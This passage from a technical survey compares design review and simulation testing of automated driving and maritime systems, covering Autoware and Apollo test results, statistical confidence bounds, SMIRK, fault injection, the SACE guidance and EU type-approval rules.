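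*Autoware Safety Analysis in cutin, cutout, and deceleration scenarios* (Tran, Tomita and Aoki, 2025) applied the standard to Autoware. In all three kinds of scenario, Autoware had collisions that the careful driver would have avoided. In one cut-in, Autoware was travelling at 30 km/h when a car doing 10 km/h cut in 11 metres ahead, moving sideways at 1.6 m/s. A driver who began braking one second after the cut-in started could have avoided the collision with moderate braking of less than 3 m/s².

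In the cut-out scenario, Autoware followed another car at 50 km/h. That car swerved out of the lane to avoid a stopped vehicle, which was then about 46 metres ahead of Autoware. In the deceleration scenario, both cars were travelling at 20 km/h when the one in front braked to a stop at 1 g, about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. Autoware collided in the cut-in and cut-out scenarios both with lidar alone and with camera and lidar combined. In the deceleration scenario, a collision was reported only with the two sensors combined, so adding the camera did not make Autoware safer there.

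The cut-out test puts Autoware at a slight disadvantage. The standard requires a two-second gap to the car in front, but Autoware often keeps a longer one. Tran and colleagues therefore made the stopped vehicle appear at the required distance when the cut-out began. In traffic, Autoware's longer gap would have given it more room to stop. Even so, Autoware collided with the vehicle at a distance that was enough for the careful driver to stop.

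### Deriving critical cases from braking and acceleration

A catalogue of scenarios may not include the cases that are hardest for a particular car. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, calculated these cases for four open-source autopilots: Apollo, Autoware and the ones that come with the simulators CARLA and LGSVL. They wanted every test to be one that the car could pass. If a test starts the car ten metres from a wall at 100 km/h, the crash can't be used to judge the software, because no software could prevent it.

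They describe what a car can do with three functions:

- *B*(*v*) is the distance it needs to stop from speed *v*.
- *AT*(*v*, *x*) is the time it takes to cover distance *x* while accelerating from speed *v*.
- *AV*(*v*, *x*) is the speed it has reached by then.

Suppose the car is joining a main road at a give-way sign. It is at distance *x*ₑ from the merging point and moving at speed *v*ₑ. Another car is approaching on the main road at the speed limit *V*, at distance *x*ₐ from the merging point. Beyond that point there is a length *x*_f of free road. The car can merge safely if

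*V* × *AT*(*v*ₑ, *x*ₑ) + *B*(*V*) ≤ *x*ₐ and *B*(*AV*(*v*ₑ, *x*ₑ)) ≤ *x*_f.

The condition on *x*ₐ leaves the approaching car enough room to brake once the merging car has joined its lane. The condition on *x*_f leaves the merging car enough room to stop if the vehicle ahead is stationary. In the critical case, both sides of each condition are equal, so there is no room to spare.

In one example, Apollo is travelling at 5 m/s and is 6.1 metres from a main road with an 80 km/h limit. It needs about 1.1 seconds to reach the merging point. The approaching car covers 24.6 metres in that time and needs another 59.5 metres to stop, so the critical distance is 84.1 metres. Li and colleagues ran cases on both sides of this value. Apollo waited when the approaching car was 84.1 metres away. At 90 metres, it merged safely in every case that had at least 5 metres of free road ahead.

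A car that passes the critical case should also pass the easier ones, because extra room should never make a safe manoeuvre unsafe. Li and colleagues call this expectation the principle of rationality. If a car follows this principle, testers can skip every case that gives it more room than one it has already passed, which removes most of the testing work.

The autopilots did not always satisfy the rationality assumption. In one set of tests, Apollo started from rest with the approaching car 90 metres away. It merged safely when there were 5 to 30 metres of free road ahead, and waited when there were 35 to 85 metres. With 90 metres or more, it set off so late that it drove into the side of the approaching car. A tester who relied on the assumption would have run only the harder case, which Apollo passed, and missed the collision.

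A test at one speed may not cover lower speeds. When Apollo brakes from 20 m/s, it stops in 50 metres and travels the last 20.4 metres after slowing to 15 m/s. If it starts braking at 15 m/s, it needs 31.7 metres, because its braking force builds up gradually.

In total, Li and colleagues ran 14,506 tests and found 3,962 defects. The table gives the share of tests with a defect.

| Scenario | Apollo | Autoware | CARLA autopilot | LGSVL autopilot |
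|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 1% | 18% | 9% | 32% |
| Changing lanes | 33% | 0% | 18% | 10% |
| Crossing at a give-way sign | 55% | 39% | 47% | 58% |
| Crossing at traffic lights | 28% | 17% | 0% | 100% |

Only 1,405 of the defects were collisions. At give-way signs, most were rule violations, such as stopping inside the junction to let another car pass. Apollo's lane changes produced 667 software failures, mainly because it could not find a workable path after starting to change lanes. In 212 tests, it stopped partway and blocked the other lane. At traffic lights, Apollo set off from rest just after the light had turned yellow. It needed more than five seconds to clear the junction, but the cross traffic got a green light after five.

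Autoware did not change lanes in any of its 381 tests, and the CARLA autopilot was too cautious at traffic lights, so the two zeros do not indicate skill. A system that never moves will pass any test that counts only collisions, so testers also need a criterion for progress.

Li and colleagues placed extra tests around the points where each autopilot switched from waiting to going, so the percentages are not failure rates for ordinary driving. They also gave the autopilots the true positions of surrounding vehicles, so perception errors could not affect the results. To make runs repeatable, they changed how Autoware schedules its software and turned off parallel processing in Apollo. The tests could therefore have missed timing faults in the normal versions.

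### Searching for failures, on roads and at sea

A search for failures needs a score for each run, because a pass alone doesn't show where to look next. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, look for situations in which several automated cars affect each other. In one of their examples, an automated car avoids a pre-programmed one, but when both cars are automated and their starting points and destinations are unchanged, they react to each other and collide.

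The tool EVITA runs a set of scenarios, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and combines and alters them to make the next set. Scenarios score well if cars often change their planned paths in response to something around them, if these changes are varied, and if few cars are involved. In tests on Apollo and on FrenetiX, a program that plans a car's path, EVITA produced a wider variety of interactions than an earlier tool, DoppelTest. Variety is only an indirect sign of danger, though, because a car that keeps adjusting its path may be avoiding trouble.

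For ships, Torben and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, score each run by how nearly it breaks a requirement. They write the requirements in Signal Temporal Logic, a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. One such requirement might be that a vessel always stays at least 50 metres from every other vessel. The score, called robustness, is then

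*ρ* = the lowest value of (distance − 50 m) during the run.

If the closest approach is 62 metres, the robustness is 12. If it is 45 metres, the robustness is −5 and the vessel has broken the requirement. A program can calculate this for thousands of runs without anyone watching them.

The next step is to estimate the robustness of untested cases. Torben and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates values between measured points and how uncertain each estimate is. It might predict a robustness of 35 ± 10 metres for one encounter and 20 ± 30 metres for another. Only the second encounter could plausibly have a robustness below zero, so the method simulates that one and updates the model with the result. It repeats this until a run breaks the requirement or the model gives a high enough probability that every case in the range would meet it.

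They tried this on a collision-avoidance system for a small high-speed vessel, with requirements for safe distance, completing the mission and following the international collision regulations (COLREGs). The method finished in a feasible time and found failures that they think would be hard to find by hand or by running every case. One weakness is that a Gaussian process normally assumes that similar cases have similar scores. A ship that passes another on the left at one angle may pass on the right at a slightly different angle. Robustness could drop sharply where the ship switches sides, and the model might miss the drop.

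Writing the rules as formulas is also difficult. The COLREGs require a crew to act "in ample time", but a program needs a specific threshold in seconds or metres. The verdict depends on that threshold, so an assessor should check who chose it and why.

The method needs only the test settings and the ship's recorded movements, so it could suit suppliers' closed systems, the subject of *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design* (Glomsrud and colleagues, 2024) uses simulation to support a safety case. It gives parts of a ferry's system contracts, each stating what a part guarantees and what it assumes about the rest of the system. Simulated crossings provide evidence that the collision-avoidance system meets its contract. This makes clear which claim each test supports and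 which assumptions engineers still have to check elsewhere.

### A driving test and a crash rate

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) published an assessment that combines selected cases with randomly varying traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* describes the method, and *Part II* gives the results. The assessment is meant for independent testers who cannot inspect the vehicle's internal workings, and is designed to find bad decisions that a system makes without malfunctioning.

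The competency test resembles a human driving test and covers 14 skills. For the cut-in, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 real examples from recorded traffic. They reduced the scenario to two parameters, the gap and the speed difference, because an outside tester cannot set the automated car's speed. For each combination, they compared how hard the car would have to brake with how hard human drivers had braked in the recordings. They dropped the trivial and impossible cases and sampled the hard ones most densely. They ran each of the resulting 36 cases three times. The car fails the skill if it collides in any run.

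Autoware passed six of the 14 skills in simulation: cut-ins, following another car, a vehicle drifting over from the next lane, pedestrians at a crossing, a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane, and traffic lights. It collided in 79% of runs with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and in 71% with an oncoming vehicle in its lane. It also failed the unprotected left turn, though only 2.6% of runs ended in a collision. All three count as failures, so the collision rates are more useful to a developer than the pass-or-fail results.

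Liu and colleagues also graded how cautious the car was, and found that Autoware over-reacted in 81% of the cut-in runs. Braking harder than other drivers expect can cause a rear-end collision, so Autoware can pass the cut-in scenario without handling it well.

The verdicts also depend on details of the test. In the May 2025 version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Autoware also passed on six skills but failed the cut-in test, which used 46 cases. In one failed test, Autoware began to brake within a second but reached only 3 m/s², when it needed more than 4.3 m/s² to avoid the collision.

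Liu and colleagues attach 95% confidence to a pass. They assume that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones, and that the harder the case, the more similar the others must be. For the cut-in, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. The 95% therefore depends on an assumption that did not hold for Apollo in the merging tests, where a small change in the free road ahead made it crash instead of waiting safely.

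Their second test, the driving intelligence test, estimates a crash rate. Autoware drives laps of a simulated town with junctions, roundabouts and other traffic. Most laps would be uneventful if the other drivers behaved normally, so the testers make dangerous behaviour more frequent and correct for it afterwards. Each run *x* receives the weight

*W*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*),

where *P* is the probability of that run in normal traffic and *q* is its probability in the test. Suppose that a driver runs a red light in one of 10,000 encounters in normal traffic, and the testers raise this to one in ten. A crash that follows then counts as a thousandth of a crash. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

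Liu and colleagues estimated from about 3,500 simulated laps that Autoware crashes 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. The ratio is probably too high, because crash records tend to omit minor bumps, while the simulation counts impacts below 5 mph. But under-reporting probably explains at most a small part of the difference.

The accuracy of the weights depends on the model of normal traffic. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in the records, but this match is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy because the team had adjusted the simulated drivers' mistakes to fit crash statistics. Real drivers may also behave differently around an automated car. As in the tests by Li and colleagues, Autoware received the true positions of other vehicles, so its crash rate excludes crashes caused by perception errors.

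The laps also revealed problems that the fixed cases missed. Autoware sometimes got stuck in a roundabout after replanning its path around an entering car, but only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. Its developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it. Autoware also stopped in a junction for a car that was facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights.

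On a test track, a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 passed all ten test cases, five for each of two skills. This shows that the method works on a commercial car, but ten cases are too few to conclude much about the Tesla.

### What a run of passes is worth

Suppose that a system fails in a fraction *p* of runs. The probability that it gets through *n* independent runs without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, a tester sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for *p*:

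*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.1% per run. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 runs would have only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure.

If Autoware's 108 collision-free cut-in runs were random samples, they would give an upper bound of about 2.7% on its collision rate in cut-ins. That is slightly above the 2.6% collision rate that made it fail the unprotected left turn. Autoware could therefore pass one skill and fail the other even if its underlying collision rate were the same in both.

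The bound is per run, so the failure rate per kilometre also depends on how often the situation arises. If a car meets a cut-in every 50 kilometres and fails in 0.1% of them, it fails once per 50,000 kilometres on average. For whole journeys, by the same formula, a system would need to drive about a million miles without a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it crashes no more often than the Michigan drivers.

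All of this requires independent runs that represent real operating conditions. If the simulation is fully repeatable, running one concrete scenario 3,000 times gives only one independent result. Running 3,000 slightly different cut-ins on a dry road gives more information, but none about rain. Each condition must also be as common in the sample as it is where the car will drive. As with a design review, the result applies only to the software version tested.

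Failures found by search do not meet these requirements. If one concrete case in 100,000 within a logical scenario ends in a collision, a good search might still find 40 such cases in 200 runs. That failure rate of 20% is 20,000 times the true one, and a better search would make the difference larger. Importance sampling also favours dangerous cases, but the testers know how much more likely they made each one and can correct for it. A search that keeps moving towards the worst results so far normally does not provide this information.

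A single collision found by a search still shows that the system can break a requirement, if the case is realistic and a safe response was possible. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because the system may be safe or the search may be poor. Testers can get some idea of how good the search is by injecting known faults into the driving software and counting how many the search finds.

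## Applying both checks to the same system

A design review and a set of simulation results for the same requirement may disagree. The following example uses illustrative numbers, not data from a real vehicle. A car in a platoon follows its leader at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a gap of 12.5 metres. The leader announces its braking by radio. The requirement is that the follower does not hit the leader if the radio messages stop just as the leader brakes.

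The reviewer finds a heartbeat check in the follower's software. The leader sends a message every 0.1 seconds, and if the follower receives nothing for 0.3 seconds, it treats the link as lost and brakes as hard as it can. This tactic suits the requirement, so the reviewer records the requirement as met.

Whether the follower stops in time depends on *T*, the delay between the leader starting to brake and the follower starting to brake. If both cars brake equally hard, they need the same distance to stop, but the follower first travels 25*T* metres at full speed. The final gap in metres is therefore

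12.5 − 25*T*.

The limit for *T* is half a second. At 0.4 seconds, 2.5 metres remain, but at 0.6 seconds the result is negative, which means the cars collide.

The timeout takes 0.3 seconds. If the software needs 0.1 seconds to issue the command and the brakes need 0.2 seconds to build up force, *T* is 0.6 seconds. The last two delays depend on the processor's workload and the brake hardware, so a tester has to measure them on the running system. Cutting the timeout to 0.1 seconds would reduce *T* to 0.4 seconds, but the follower would then brake hard whenever a single message was lost.

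Even a delay of 0.4 seconds is safe only if the two cars' brakes are equally good. If the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower at 5.7 m/s², the follower needs another 2.7 metres to stop and hits the leader. A tester who gives every simulated car the same brakes would miss this collision.

### What each combination of results means

| | Simulation pass | Simulation fail |
|---|---|---|
| Review pass | The design has a suitable safeguard, and the car stayed safe in the cases tested. Check that the tests triggered the safeguard, then try harder cases. | The safeguard is too slow, too weak or badly connected, or the simulator is wrong. Find out which, correct it and repeat both checks. |
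| Review fail | The test was too easy, something else kept the car safe, or the reviewer overlooked a safeguard. Find the reason before relying on the pass. | The design has a gap, and the test shows what it can lead to. Add a safeguard, then review and test the new design. |

A simulation pass does not make up for a safeguard that the reviewer found missing, though a team under time pressure may be tempted to accept it. Suppose the follower has no heartbeat check, and the tester interrupts the radio for only 0.1 seconds. The braking message arrives 0.1 seconds late, the software and brakes take their usual 0.3 seconds, and the car stops with 2.5 metres to spare. It passes only because the tester chose a short interruption, and it would crash if the interruption lasted one second.

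A heartbeat check gives the assessor a reason to expect the same response to any interruption longer than the timeout, including those nobody tested. Without a safeguard, the assessor must rely on statistics from the simulation runs, which apply only to interruptions like those tested.

Sometimes the car has a safeguard that the reviewer did not connect with the requirement, such as emergency braking that uses its own radar. The assessor should then add it to the design documents as a safeguard for this requirement, because a later developer may otherwise weaken it without knowing that the platoon depends on it. The emergency braking could also hide a useless heartbeat check by stopping the car first, so the tester should repeat some runs with the radar switched off.

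### SMIRK, from hazard analysis to test results

SMIRK, the simulated system that brakes for pedestrians, uses a radar to detect objects and a neural network to decide from camera images whether they are pedestrians. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* starts from the system requirement that SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team's hazard analysis found that SMIRK can violate this requirement in two ways, by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something else, which the team calls ghost braking. A missed pedestrian is the more severe hazard, but a driver can still brake for the pedestrian and can do almost nothing about a sudden unwanted stop.

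The team then formally inspected the requirements and the data specification. Reviewers read each document on their own before a joint meeting. Afterwards, the reviewers who had found problems checked that the authors had fixed them.

The design includes a safeguard against ghost braking. A second network compresses and rebuilds the part of the image that shows the object. It rebuilds unfamiliar objects badly, so when the error is large, SMIRK rejects the object. Engineers who had not helped develop the detector tested it on 208,884 new simulated images, with and without this safeguard.

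| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false positives, and the safeguard brought the rate well below it. But the safeguard also made SMIRK miss nearby pedestrians about 18 times as often. Across all distances, it added 2,762 images with a missed pedestrian, of which 2,546 showed men, 13 showed women, and the rest showed children. The overall miss rate stayed within its limit, so someone who looked only at the pass/fail result would not notice that the safeguard performs poorly on male figures.

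In the last row of the table, the written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the team compared the results with a limit of 3%. With the safeguard on, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. An assessor tracing a requirement from design to tests therefore needs to check that its numbers stay the same.

Knowing the design also changes how to interpret the miss rate of one image in 30. Once the safeguard has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it. A single miss can therefore be serious even though SMIRK processes at least ten images a second, because a clearer image a moment later does not correct the mistake.

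The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a simple shape, such as a cone. They chose these from 2,754 combinations so that every pair of parameter values occurred at least once. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes, both in these runs and in repeats with slightly altered values.

The car still hit two of the pedestrians. Both runs passed because the criterion required only that SMIRK begin to brake. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before the impact. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s and hit them at 15.99 m/s. The car had about a second to brake and should have lost several metres per second in that time, so this result needed an explanation. A criterion based on collisions or impact speed would have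 drawn attention to it.

Testing also changed the design. The safeguard could not reliably distinguish a cylinder from a pedestrian at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. A reviewer who marks the safeguard as present should therefore also record the distance below which it is switched off.

### One model for the analysis and the tests

For SMIRK, people carried the requirements from one step to the next. *An Integrated System Design and Safety Framework for Model-based Safety Assessment* (Krishnan, 2021) automates much of this work for a forward collision warning system, which responds when the car gets too close to a vehicle ahead. The safety goals are that the system must not respond late, fail to respond or respond when it should not.

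An engineer describes the system in SysML and lists how each function can fail, using guide words such as "too high", "delayed" and "lost". For each failure, the engineer notes which safety goals it would violate and which safeguard could help. A program turns these notes into fault trees. It then injects the same failures into a version of the system running in the CARLA simulator, checks whether the same safety goals are violated and writes the results back into the SysML model.

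The program injected 40 single failures and three pairs of failures in each of three scenarios. The scenarios come from the US road-safety regulator's test for such systems, which sets a minimum time to collision at which the system must respond.

| Vehicle ahead | Required TTC | TTC without faults | Runs that violated a goal, of 43 | Runs with no response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 2.1 s | 2.49 s | 12 | 7 |
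| Braking | 2.4 s | 2.67 s | 20 | 6 |
| Slower | 2.0 s | 2.74 s | 22 | 8 |

The system passed the regulator's test in all three scenarios without faults, but violated a safety goal in 54 of 129 runs with faults. In 21 of those 54 runs, it never responded. Some of the other violations were minor, because Krishnan judged lateness against the fault-free run. In one case, the system responded only 0.1 seconds later than normal, at a TTC of 2.64 seconds, and the regulator requires at least 2.0.

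The simulation corrected the engineer's analysis in many places. In the fault tree for late responses, the program added or removed 23 events. Another requirement limits how fast the car may turn. The engineer had linked it to two steering failures, but in simulation five different steering failures violated it.

The additions to the tree are more convincing than the removals. The updated tree keeps only failures that caused a late response in at least one of three scenarios, all on a straight road. A failure that is harmless there could still be dangerous on a bend. Removing it treats a simulation pass as proof that the design needs no safeguard against that failure.

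Krishnan also tested a safeguard that the engineer had chosen during the analysis, a second location sensor that takes over when the first one fails. Four of the six location failures violated a safety goal in each of the first two scenarios without this sensor, and five did in the third, but none did in any scenario once it was added.

This shows that a working backup would help, but it is weaker evidence that the car would switch to it when needed. Within each scenario, the response time with the backup was almost the same whether the first sensor went silent or reported a wrong position. A real car can easily detect a silent sensor, but when two sensors disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. The simulation seems to treat every failure as detected.

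### Valet parking and Apollo

Other projects connect requirements to simulation but don't give a verdict from both checks. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023), from the car-parts maker Denso, describes a car that parks itself after the driver gets out. The safety goal is that the car never hits a pedestrian while moving. The ODD limits the car to 2.8 m/s (10 km/h). At that speed, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² stops within two metres, so the goal is far easier to meet than on a road.

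They derived requirements for detecting pedestrians, planning a path, following it and braking. One requires full braking when a pedestrian is within a set distance and the time to collision is below a set limit. They give both limits as symbols, without values, so an outsider cannot check whether the requirement is strict enough. In the test scenario, two pedestrians walk out from between parked cars, and the nearer one may hide the other. A search tool varies the details of the scenario to find collisions.

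Esen and Liao's most useful result involved objects not covered by the safety goal, which mentions only pedestrians. When they placed an unfamiliar object such as an animal in the car park, the detector usually failed to recognise it. A runtime monitor, which compares the detector's output with separate estimates of depth and motion, raised the risk level and signalled another safeguard to stop the car. They use this to show how test results can lead to new training data, in this case images of animals. They do not report how often the monitor misses an object or raises a false alarm.

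In *Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Platforms Using Digital Twin Simulation*, Awaad, Elged and colleagues connected Apollo 8.0 to CARLA and to a program that checks three rules drawn from the ISO standards, covering the distance to the car ahead, the speed limit and the collision rate. Apollo broke none of them in 135 seconds of ordinary driving behind another car. When the team changed Apollo's planning code to double the speed limit, the program recorded 227 violations in 120 seconds.

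The number of violations is a poor measure of severity, because the program checks the rules at every simulation step and can count one event many times. In two other tests, it recorded many collision violations although each had only one collision. The distance rule also depends heavily on the assumed response time of 0.01 seconds. For two cars travelling at 30 km/h, this gives a minimum gap of about 9 metres, but a response time of half a second would increase it to more than 20 metres.

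The experiment shows that the program can detect errors that the team planted in Apollo's planning software. Awaad and colleagues did not review Apollo's design, and the earlier review of Apollo 7.0 cannot substitute for one because it examined a different version and covered perception rather than planning.

Of these four studies, only those on SMIRK and the collision warning system test the same requirements used in the design work and report the results. The Twizy platooning review covered only the design. Two cases are too few to estimate how often the checks disagree, and both systems exist only in simulation.

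### From results to a safety case

An assessor who has results from both design review and simulation still needs to state what each result supports. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides patterns for stating this. The University of York publishes the guidance, which covers robots and medical devices as well as cars. Each pattern starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims through an argument, and ends in evidence such as a review report or a test log.

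In SACE, a design review supports the claim that the design is good enough for the system to meet its requirements, and test results support the separate claim that the system does meet them. A team using SACE makes both claims at each level of the design, from the whole vehicle down to its subsystems. SMIRK's team used AMLAS, York's companion method for learned components, so in a SACE safety case for a whole car, their work would support the claims about one component.

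SACE also marks points in the argument where the team must justify its confidence, for example its confidence that its list of hazards is complete. The table applies some of SACE's claims to the platoon example. The doubts are illustrative, and each would defeat the claim beside it if true.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The team has identified all hazardous scenarios | Hazard analysis, checked by an independent expert | Nobody considered a leader that brakes harder than the follower can |
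| The design is free of hazardous errors | Design review report | The heartbeat timer and the braking software share a processor and can freeze together |
| The tests are sufficient | Verification plan | Every interruption was short, and every road was dry |
| The simulator represents the real car | Comparison with measurements | The simulated brakes act at once, but the real ones take 0.2 seconds |

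If the doubt about the brakes is justified, the verdict would be reversed. With brakes that act at once, *T* is 0.4 seconds and the follower stops 2.5 metres short of the leader. With the real brakes, *T* is 0.6 seconds and the follower crashes. The test log would then support a false claim even though everything recorded in it was accurate.

Hawkins and colleagues also warn that a design can meet every requirement and still do something dangerous. The shorter heartbeat timeout, for example, prevents the collision with the leader but could make the follower brake hard for no reason in front of the car behind. SACE therefore requires a new analysis whenever the team changes the design to remove a hazard. The team must also explain how its tests and proofs together give adequate verification, which a list of passes does not show.

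### Why two passes are not independent

In SACE, the safety requirements come from a list of hazardous scenarios. Reviewers and testers both work from those requirements, so both can miss a hazard that isn't on the list.

One of SACE's examples is a delivery robot in an office. Some sensors, such as lidar, cannot detect a wall made of translucent material, so Hawkins and colleagues advise including the wall materials in the description of the office. Suppose the description leaves this out. The reviewer confirms that the robot has a sensor for detecting walls, and the tester gives the simulated office only opaque ones. Both checks pass, but in the real office the robot fails to detect a glass partition and drives into it.

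If reviewers miss 20% of dangerous flaws, testers miss 10%, and their misses are independent, both miss only 2%. But if 5% of flaws involve hazards that are not on the list, both checks miss all of those. If the earlier rates apply to the rest, the share that escapes both checks is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 6.9%. Cutting each check's miss rate for listed hazards to a tenth would reduce this only to about 5%. Redundant channels with a common cause of failure have the same problem.

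The checks can share more than a hazard list. Krishnan used one model for the fault trees and the fault injection, which prevents inconsistencies between them, but an error in the model can then make both produce the same wrong result. The simulator also limited the analysis. The framework could not inject camera, lidar or radar faults, so Krishnan listed no failures for three of the system's seven subsystems, including the sensors that detect lanes and obstacles, and neither check could find a problem there. For SMIRK, a single simulator produced the training images, the test images and the driving scenarios, so all the test evidence has the same gaps.

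Assessors can reduce the dependence by making the list more complete. SACE recommends going through each decision a system makes and considering each combination of what is actually there, what the system detects and what it then does. For a car at a roundabout, this reveals that the car may enter in front of a cyclist it has not detected. It may also stop for a cyclist who isn't there, and a car behind may then run into it.

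Testers can also look for problems that are not on the list, as Esen and Liao did with animals. Recording every collision and near miss helps, even those that break no written requirement.

Reviewers and testers could also list hazards separately before comparing their lists, which would let them estimate how many hazards both missed. SMIRK's team used a statistical method called capture-recapture to estimate how many problems their document inspections had missed, and it could work for hazards too. Suppose the reviewers list 40 hazards, the testers list 30, and 24 are on both lists. The testers found 24 of the reviewers' 40, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all hazards, the total is 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because a hazard that is hard for one team to imagine is usually hard for the other too.

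## How regulators and certifiers combine the two checks

An approval authority can draw up its own hazard list because it did not build the vehicle. In the European Union, a manufacturer must get type approval from an authority before selling a new type of vehicle. The authority, or a technical service (a testing organisation that acts for it), audits the manufacturer's documents and then tests the vehicle.

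*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains the European Commission's rules for driverless vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and for cars that park themselves.

### What the manufacturer submits

The main document is the safety concept, which describes the measures that keep the vehicle free of unreasonable risk. It has to cover both malfunctions and performance insufficiencies.

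The manufacturer must explain how the design copes with both. The regulation gives four examples, which are safety tactics under other names: falling back to a partial system, using a separate redundant system, using diverse systems that do the same job, and limiting or removing the automated function. If the design relies on a backup, the manufacturer must also explain how the vehicle switches to it, how the system checks itself and where the backup stops being effective. An EU auditor would therefore look at the kind of selector that made such a difference in Kölbl and Leue's two architectures, although nobody has to calculate its effect.

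A hazard analysis supports the safety concept. It has to work down from hazards to the design, as a fault tree does, and up from the design to hazards, as a failure mode and effects analysis does.

The manufacturer also sets the criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative figure. A fleet would need to run for about 30 million hours without a death to show this with 95% confidence, according to the formula for runs without a failure. That would take 1,500 vehicles five and a half years at ten hours a day. The authority therefore has to base its decision on an argument that combines the design, simulations and a limited amount of driving.

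### The audit and the tests that follow

The authority makes spot checks rather than reading everything. It checks whether the safety argument is logical, whether the manufacturer has built what the documents describe, and whether the validation plans cover a reasonable range of scenarios. It then requests tests on specific points raised in the audit.

In some of these tests, the tester injects a fault in a single unit by applying the signals that the faulty unit would produce, and the vehicle's reaction must match the hazard analysis. If, according to the documents, the car will stop in its lane when the front radar fails, the tester can cut off the radar's signal and see whether the car stops. This checks the design review's prediction on the real vehicle. But the model form for the results refers to single failures, so a common cause that disables two units may go untested unless the authority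 thinks to test it.

The authority must also carry out or witness a minimum list of physical tests, wherever they are relevant to the ODD. These include lane keeping, junctions, cut-ins, and pedestrians and cyclists crossing the road. The authority chooses the speeds, positions and other parameters itself, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune the system to known cases.

Several tests have numerical pass marks. In a cut-in, the vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision (TTC) is above

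*v* ÷ 2*β* + *ρ* + *τ* ÷ 2

when the other road user is 30 centimetres into the lane. Here *v* is the difference in speed, *β* is the braking the vehicle can achieve, *ρ* is the time it needs to start braking (0.1 seconds) and *τ* is the time the brakes take to reach full force.

| Speed difference | Threshold, seated and belted passengers (*β* = 6 m/s², *τ* = 0.3 s) | Threshold, standing or unbelted passengers (*β* = 2.4 m/s², *τ* = 0.12 s) |
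|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s | 1.32 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s | 2.47 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 3.63 s |

The threshold rises with speed, unlike the fixed one that Shekar and Arab used. It is also fairly lenient. In the cut-in that Autoware failed, the speed difference was 20 km/h and the TTC was 2 seconds when the other car began to change lanes. The TTC was probably still above the 0.71-second threshold when that car entered the lane, so a vehicle that drove like this would not meet the EU requirement.

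When a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h, but it does not have to avoid the collision.

### When a simulation result counts

Manufacturers seeking EU approval can use simulation to verify the safety concept, especially in scenarios that are hard to stage on a track or a road. They must first show that the virtual toolchain, meaning the whole set of simulation programs and models, is credible for that purpose. Simulation cannot replace the minimum physical tests required for approval.

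The evidence goes into a "simulation handbook", which the authority assesses. In outline, the manufacturer has to do the following.

1. Describe what the toolchain simulates, what it assumes and where its limits are.
2. Record the version of each model and the data behind it, and show that the people who validate and use the toolchain are competent.
3. Check the code for mistakes, estimate numerical errors and look for inputs that produce unrealistic behaviour.
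4. Vary the inputs to find out which ones affect the results most.
5. Compare simulated results with physical measurements, using stated metrics and thresholds.
6. Estimate the uncertainty of the results and add safety margins where necessary.

The platoon example shows why the last three steps matter. If the engineers know the follower's brake delay only to within 0.15 seconds, the final gap at 25 m/s is uncertain by 3.75 metres. A simulated stop with 2.5 metres to spare therefore does not establish that the real cars would not collide.

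The assessment ends by defining the range of uses for which the toolchain is credible. For example, a simulator that the manufacturer has compared only with driving on dry roads could not support a claim about snow. Models with random elements must also be exactly repeatable on demand, which helps engineers trace a failure. The changes that make runs repeatable can hide timing faults, as happened in Li and colleagues' tests of Apollo.

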